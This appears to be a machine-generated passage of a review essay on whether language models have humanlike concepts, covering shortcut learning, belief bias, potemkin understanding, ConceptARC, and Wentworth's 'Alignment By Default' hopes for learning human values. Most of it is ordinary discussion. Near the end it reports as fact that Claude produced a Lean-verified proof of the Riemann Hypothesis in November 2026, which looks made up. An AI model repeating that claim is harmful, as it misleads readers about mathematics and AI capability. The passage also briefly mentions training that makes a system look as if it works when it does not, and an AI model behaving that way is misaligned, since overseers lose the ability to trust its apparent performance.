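Here x is an input, and do(z) means setting the properties to chosen values. M is the network's answer after this change, and G is the answer the correct rule would give. S measures how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1, and C is the average of S over many inputs and settings.

A model that relies on a shortcut can answer every ordinary item correctly and still have a low C, because its answers change with the wrong property. But C is unreliable, even when it is high, if altering one property also alters others, as with the attention head that carried more than the choice between adding and subtracting. Researchers also have to decide beforehand which properties ought to matter. This is easy for verb agreement and much harder for entailment, which can depend on almost anything in the two sentences.

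Some linguists also use the distinction to dismiss language models, assuming that the models learn only how people use language and nothing of the competence behind it. *Language Models as Models of Language* calls this dismissal premature, because experiments can test the assumption by controlling a model's training data and intervening on its internal workings.

### Success without the competence

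Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily suspect a successful model of being like a student who cheats and passes a test without knowing the subject, but much less often consider that a failing model might be like a good student who panics. The suspicion of cheating is often justified, though. A model that had stored a large table of sums would answer many questions correctly without being competent at addition, because it couldn't handle a sum that was missing from the table.

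Methods that reveal hidden competence can also make a model seem competent when it is not. A model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied" only because "child has" is a more common pair of words than "child have", without using any rule about subjects and verbs. GPT-2's nearly perfect scores on the shorter nested sentences might have suggested that it had mastered agreement, but its scores fell below chance when three words were added.

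Auxiliary factors can help a model as well as hinder it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It correctly decoded 51% of the messages that were likely sentences but only 13% of the unlikely ones. The decoding rule was the same for both, so a test with only likely sentences would have made GPT-4 look much better at following it. Later reasoning models did much better on such tasks, but the likelihood of the message still affected their accuracy.

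Researchers should therefore hold a model's success to the same kind of standard as an excuse for its failure. They should name the cue that might explain the success, remove it and check whether the model still succeeds on new items. The language models that did well on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free pairs meet this standard for simple inferences and the best-known cues.

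## From shortcut findings to claims about concepts

Some researchers argue that shortcuts show that language models lack humanlike concepts. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. When a cue and a concept point to different answers, the model follows the cue.
2. A system with the humanlike concept would follow the concept.
3. So the model doesn't have the humanlike concept.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes a similar argument about reasoning in general. It compares a model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve new problems in the same format. If a puzzle has an unfamiliar twist, people can adapt but the model may fail. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It concludes that claims of humanlike reasoning are "insufficiently supported" because models' abilities have limited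 robustness. That conclusion is easier to defend because it doesn't require showing that the claims are false.

### Whether models follow the cue

BERT fits the argument well, since its answers mostly followed the cue on the HANS items where overlap misleads.

Newer models are often influenced by a cue without following it consistently. Qwen2.5-32B still judged most syllogisms correctly when plausibility pointed to the wrong answer, and the models that Yoon and colleagues tested often changed their answers in response to "not".

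Training models to reason can also make them more consistent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better than most other models on most tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. Their advantage was largest on a test that gives credit only if a model answers every question of a given type correctly.

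If a model follows the cue on 40% of diagnostic items and the concept on the rest, the argument holds only if someone with the concept would hardly ever follow the cue, which is a strong assumption.

### Whether people follow the concept

People's belief bias already casts doubt on that assumption. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested it by giving 142 people and 46 language models short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible endings. In one description, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove.

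People averaged 71%, compared with 50% for guessing, and small changes in wording affected their answers. When the item was about coffee, 79% correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was about stew. Nearly everyone in the study presumably knew that a stove doesn't heat a pot on the table, so people can have the relevant concepts and still give answers inconsistent with them.

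Inattention doesn't fully explain the errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who got an item wrong were likely to get it wrong again later, and some defended their answers. But they may have been trying to make sense of the story. Writers rarely mention a stove without a reason, so a reader might assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. If so, the same explanation could apply to a model that answers "Madrid" to a strange question about Spain.

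The models tended to make the same mistakes as people. Across the kinds of question, Gemma 4 12B's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan looked for two kinds of attention head. One kind affected the answer mainly when a relation changed, such as "north of" to "south of". The other affected it mainly when an irrelevant object changed, such as a painting to a mountain. Switching off the heads that responded to objects made the model's answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to relations had less effect than switching off random heads.

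The researchers conclude that models give humanlike answers by matching patterns, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning. The evidence about people is indirect, because the researchers did not intervene on people's brains as they did on the model. In the model, switching off the object heads also lowered accuracy more, so part of the loss of resemblance to people may come from general damage.

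The sceptical argument is therefore strongest when people have taken the same test and done much better than the models. That is true of HANS, at least for fairly careful readers. Yoon and colleagues' negated questions don't meet this condition, because nobody reported how people answered them.

### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) base their main argument on the difference between human and model errors. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

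An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. That is usually enough to test people, because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of systematic ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

To state this exactly, the researchers define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant text x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

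If f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, a person who gets every item in S right must have understood the concept, but this guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. A model might have an interpretation that no person would have, one that agrees with f\* on all of S but differs elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding.

In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't. The researchers say no person would give this combination of answers.

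They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first had to define the concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They had to judge whether something was an example (classify), produce an example that met certain constraints (generate), and change a text so that it did or didn't count as one (edit):

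| Task | Reported failure rate | Range across models | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

The reported classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this inflates the numbers and halves the rates for all three tasks. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the classification rates, so the reply's figure of 20% for the other two tasks is probably too low.

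### Consistent models that still fail

A model might fail because it has a wrong but stable idea of a concept, or because it has conflicting ideas of it. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 2%.

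The researchers' conclusion that models' representations of concepts are incoherent doesn't fit the reasoning models well. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, yet it got about 24% of the classification items and 52% of the editing items wrong. Most of its errors must have another cause, such as a stable misunderstanding or difficulty with the tasks themselves.

A second, automatic test used questions from MMLU. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. For example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then graded this answer as incorrect. Across all the models, the grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases.

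Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because the test misses a model that makes the same mistake when answering and when grading. But the test can also overcount, because a model that miscounts the generations when grading may still have the concept of a third cousin.

### What a correct definition shows about people

The argument depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no such person would make, but they didn't give people the tests. But according to the LessWrong reply, students often memorise definitions they can't apply.

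Some evidence supports that objection. Studdiford and Lupyan describe an earlier experiment by Lupyan in which people could state the rule for telling odd from even numbers but often mistook 798 for odd. Many of those who got it right still said 798 was "less even" than 400. If a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use of a concept as simple as even numbers, it is a doubtful keystone for the sunk cost fallacy.

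The researchers anticipated part of this problem. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, which made later success only slightly more likely. However, they counted a model as understanding the concept only if it then got ten more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

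The human comparison matters most for the psychological concepts. The test items for these concepts included 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists judged which biases the posts showed. Ordinary people who know what a sunk cost is might often disagree with those judgments, so a model's disagreement with them is easier to excuse than a failure to write rhyming lines.

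### Definitions in newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, ran a related test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing important words. The models had to judge whether each definition was correct.

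Most of the models detected false definitions well but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, as it often noticed a problem and accepted the definition anyway. The researchers had instead expected models to recognise the correct definitions, which were probably in their training data, and to miss the subtle changes in the false ones.

A model that rejects most definitions will catch most of the false ones, so catching them isn't evidence of understanding here. But the models had only to judge whether a definition was correct, with no standard specified. Official definitions can be loose, and a knowledgeable person might object to some of them. The test therefore shows that these models are unreliable judges of definitions, which is a narrower failing than being unable to use the concepts.

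In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), Claude Opus defined concepts such as forgiving, looked for counterexamples and repaired its definitions, but the definitions didn't steadily improve. This is weak evidence about whether Claude has the concepts, since people who know when they have forgiven someone would also struggle to define forgiving.

### Other explanations for the same failure

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a more careful version of the sceptical argument, which they call the robustness strategy. They compare it to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had cheated or memorised the answers. Applied to a model, the strategy has three steps:

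1. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, which no longer best explains its successes.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be informative, but they argue that a failure does not count against a capacity if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity.

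Bayes' rule shows how much depends on these other explanations. If C means that the model has the concept and F that it fails the test, then

P(C | F) = P(F | C) P(C) / [P(F | C) P(C) + P(F | not C) P(not C)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 50% chance of having the concept before it is tested. A model without the concept would fail the test 90% of the time, and a model with it would fail 30% of the time for other reasons. After a failure, the probability that the model has the concept falls to 25%. If a better test reduced those other failures to 5%, a failure would lower the probability to about 5%.

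One alternative explanation is that the model can't easily perceive what the question is about. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. Grzankowski and colleagues consider this closer to a problem of perception than of thought. Researchers can check such an explanation by separating the letters with spaces. (Millière and Rathkopf's auxiliary factors are explanations of this general type.)

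Another possibility is that models give a familiar answer too quickly, as people do. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily say "two", although they know it was Noah's Ark. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to treat his son says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when the mother had died in the crash, or when the story stressed that the surgeon was a man.

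Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people may be less easily fooled by the altered riddle than language models are. People and models could also get it wrong for different reasons, as people and BERT probably do with passive sentences. But the comparison does show that giving a stock answer to an altered question doesn't rule out knowing better.

### How much the concept includes

Another explanation is that the model lacks a different piece of knowledge. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a well-known theory-of-mind test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The person can't see inside and so believes it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman changed the test by making the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often got the altered one wrong.

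Pi and colleagues later found that many errors on Ullman's altered tests happened because the models failed to infer physical details, such as that people can see through a transparent bag. Stating these details in the prompt corrected many of the errors. The researchers concluded that the models could represent beliefs but lacked enough knowledge of the physical world.

This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what counts as theory of mind. Once the model is told in the prompt that the person can see the popcorn, it only has to infer that someone who sees popcorn believes there is popcorn. If working out what a person can see is part of theory of mind, then the model no longer has to do the whole task.

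The specificity problem, as Grzankowski and colleagues call it, is deciding which features of a human capacity are essential to it and which merely accompany it in people. The concept of entailment raises the same problem. If having the concept requires never letting plausibility affect a judgment of validity, most people lack it, but if it only requires distinguishing valid from invalid arguments most of the time, Qwen2.5-32B has it. Another test score can't settle which standard is right, so researchers who claim that a model lacks a concept should state what would count as having it.

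### General methods that people don't use

Sceptics may also discount a model's success when it reaches the answer in an unusual way. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that any substantial difference between a model's method and the human one shows that the model's method isn't general.

Their example is addition. If a model learned a method that worked for any two numbers, it would be competent at addition even if no person added that way. Competence depends on whether the method is general, which researchers have to test separately from whether it resembles ours.

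Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that human thought is the only appropriate standard, because models learn from human text and people are the only clear example of thinking with language. They reply that human capacities are a good place to start looking, but a system need not match them to count as competent.

The sceptic can accept all of this and still maintain that models lack *humanlike* concepts. A model whose method was general but very unlike a human's would have the competence without the humanlike concept.

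In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that a model can score highly without having humanlike concepts. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, slightly more than the human participants (73%).

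The researchers also asked for each puzzle's rule in words. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but the code numbers were arbitrary. The best models often gave rules like this, and they stated the intended concept considerably less often than people did.

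A rule like Claude's is a shortcut that the test failed to catch, not an alien competence, because changing the colours could break it. The format of the puzzles also encouraged such rules, since the models received the grids as numbers and people saw pictures. When the models received pictures, o3's score fell to 6%, or 29% when it could run its own programs, but a substantial share of the models' rules then expressed the intended concept. Scores alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts when the grids were numbers and understated it when they were pictures.

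Mathematics provides a clearer case of success that shortcuts can't explain. On 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released the day before. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The proof has 17 million lines, and several independent programs confirmed that it is valid. There was no known proof to imitate, and a plausible but invalid step would have failed the checks.

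Yet the proof doesn't show that Claude has humanlike mathematical concepts. The checks establish that the theorem follows, however the proof was found. The Lean and Mathlib communities still look forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a related notion of "alien" science, meaning coherent ideas that human researchers would be unlikely to think of but could evaluate once stated.

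In everyday reasoning, too, more accurate models can answer less like people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87% on Studdiford and Lupyan's questions, well above the human average. Their answers were less like people's than those of some weaker models, because the two models avoided mistakes that people made.

A model can prove theorems or add numbers by an unfamiliar method without any problem, as long as the method is general, because the right answer doesn't depend on what people think. But people's considered judgments at least partly determine what counts as harmful or honest, so a model can't have a correct concept of harm or honesty that systematically departs from those judgments. It could still apply the concept by an unfamiliar method, provided that it reached the same verdicts.

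### The hope that models learn human concepts

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) is an influential argument that ordinary training might produce an AI with human values. A system that predicts the world well has to predict people, so it must contain information about what they value. But a simulation of every molecule in a person would too, and nobody would know where to find it. The question is whether a model stores this information in a simple form that people or further training could pick out.

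Wentworth's optimism rests on the idea that some concepts are natural abstractions, which summarize the information about a thing that matters far away from it. Someone across a field from a tree may need to know that it is a tree, but not the exact position of each molecule in it. The concept "tree" should therefore be useful to a system with limited capacity, and networks trained only to predict often represent trees by a single neuron or direction. Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70% that such networks would also have a simple representation of human values. Wentworth has since become more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but remains less sure about human values themselves.

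Once a model represents human values, developers train it on imperfect judgments about what people want. Wentworth hopes that the model will fit these judgments by using the representation it already has, instead of learning the quirks of how people gave them. Wentworth gave this a 10–20% chance if the representation exists, which makes the overall approach about 10% likely to work. Wentworth worried most that training would shape the system to look as if it worked when it did not.

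The hope combines three claims, and different shortcuts threaten each of them:

- The model represents the human concept.
- The concept governs the model's answers.
- The concept still governs them in unfamiliar cases.

**Representation.** The clearest evidence against this claim is BERT's fall to chance on the mirrored arguments, but BERT was a small model with little training data for that task. The overlap between validity and plausibility is more relevant to recent models, and it suggests that a network can represent a concept in a simple form without cleanly separating it from a related one. If a model's direction for honesty overlapped in the same way with a direction for sounding confident, developers who strengthened one would also strengthen the other. Nobody has shown that these directions overlap, but finding a direction that predicts honest answers wouldn't rule it out.

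**Control over answers.** Negation is the main reason to doubt that a model's concepts control its answers. The models that Zhou and colleagues studied nearly always responded to "not" but often still gave the wrong answer. Similarly, in the car wash scenarios, a model can take some account of the car having to be there and still recommend walking. In both cases the relevant information affects the answer without deciding it. A model could likewise represent that an action is harmful but give this too little weight against a strong cue that the action is routine.

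Position bias is weaker evidence against humanlike concepts, since it mostly affects choices between closely matched options, and developers can often cancel it by changing their order. The evidence from partial questions is weaker still.

**Unfamiliar cases.** The 100 fine-tuned BERTs are a small-scale test of the step that Wentworth considered least likely to work. The right representation was probably available to all of them, but so was the shortcut. How much each model relied on either depended on chance, and a developer couldn't have used the models' ordinary test scores to choose the ones that relied least on the shortcut.

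Larger pretrained models relied on overlap much less, which suggests that models can become less dependent on shortcuts. But in this case researchers knew which shortcut to look for. For a concept like harm, they would first have to guess which cues a model might be using.

Mancoridis and colleagues' point about exams applies to safety tests. An employer can learn a lot about a person's judgment from a few dozen well-chosen questions, because people who answer them well rarely have bizarre gaps elsewhere. Developers can't assume that good answers make such gaps unlikely in a model until they know what kinds of mistakes it makes.

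These shortcut studies measured judgments of entailment, validity and facts, not judgments of harm. To extend them to harm, researchers could test pairs of requests in which a likely cue, such as alarming words, suggests the wrong answer. A question about how to kill a stuck computer process sounds violent but is harmless, while a polite request for an elderly relative's bank password may be harmful. A model that judged by alarming words would get both wrong.
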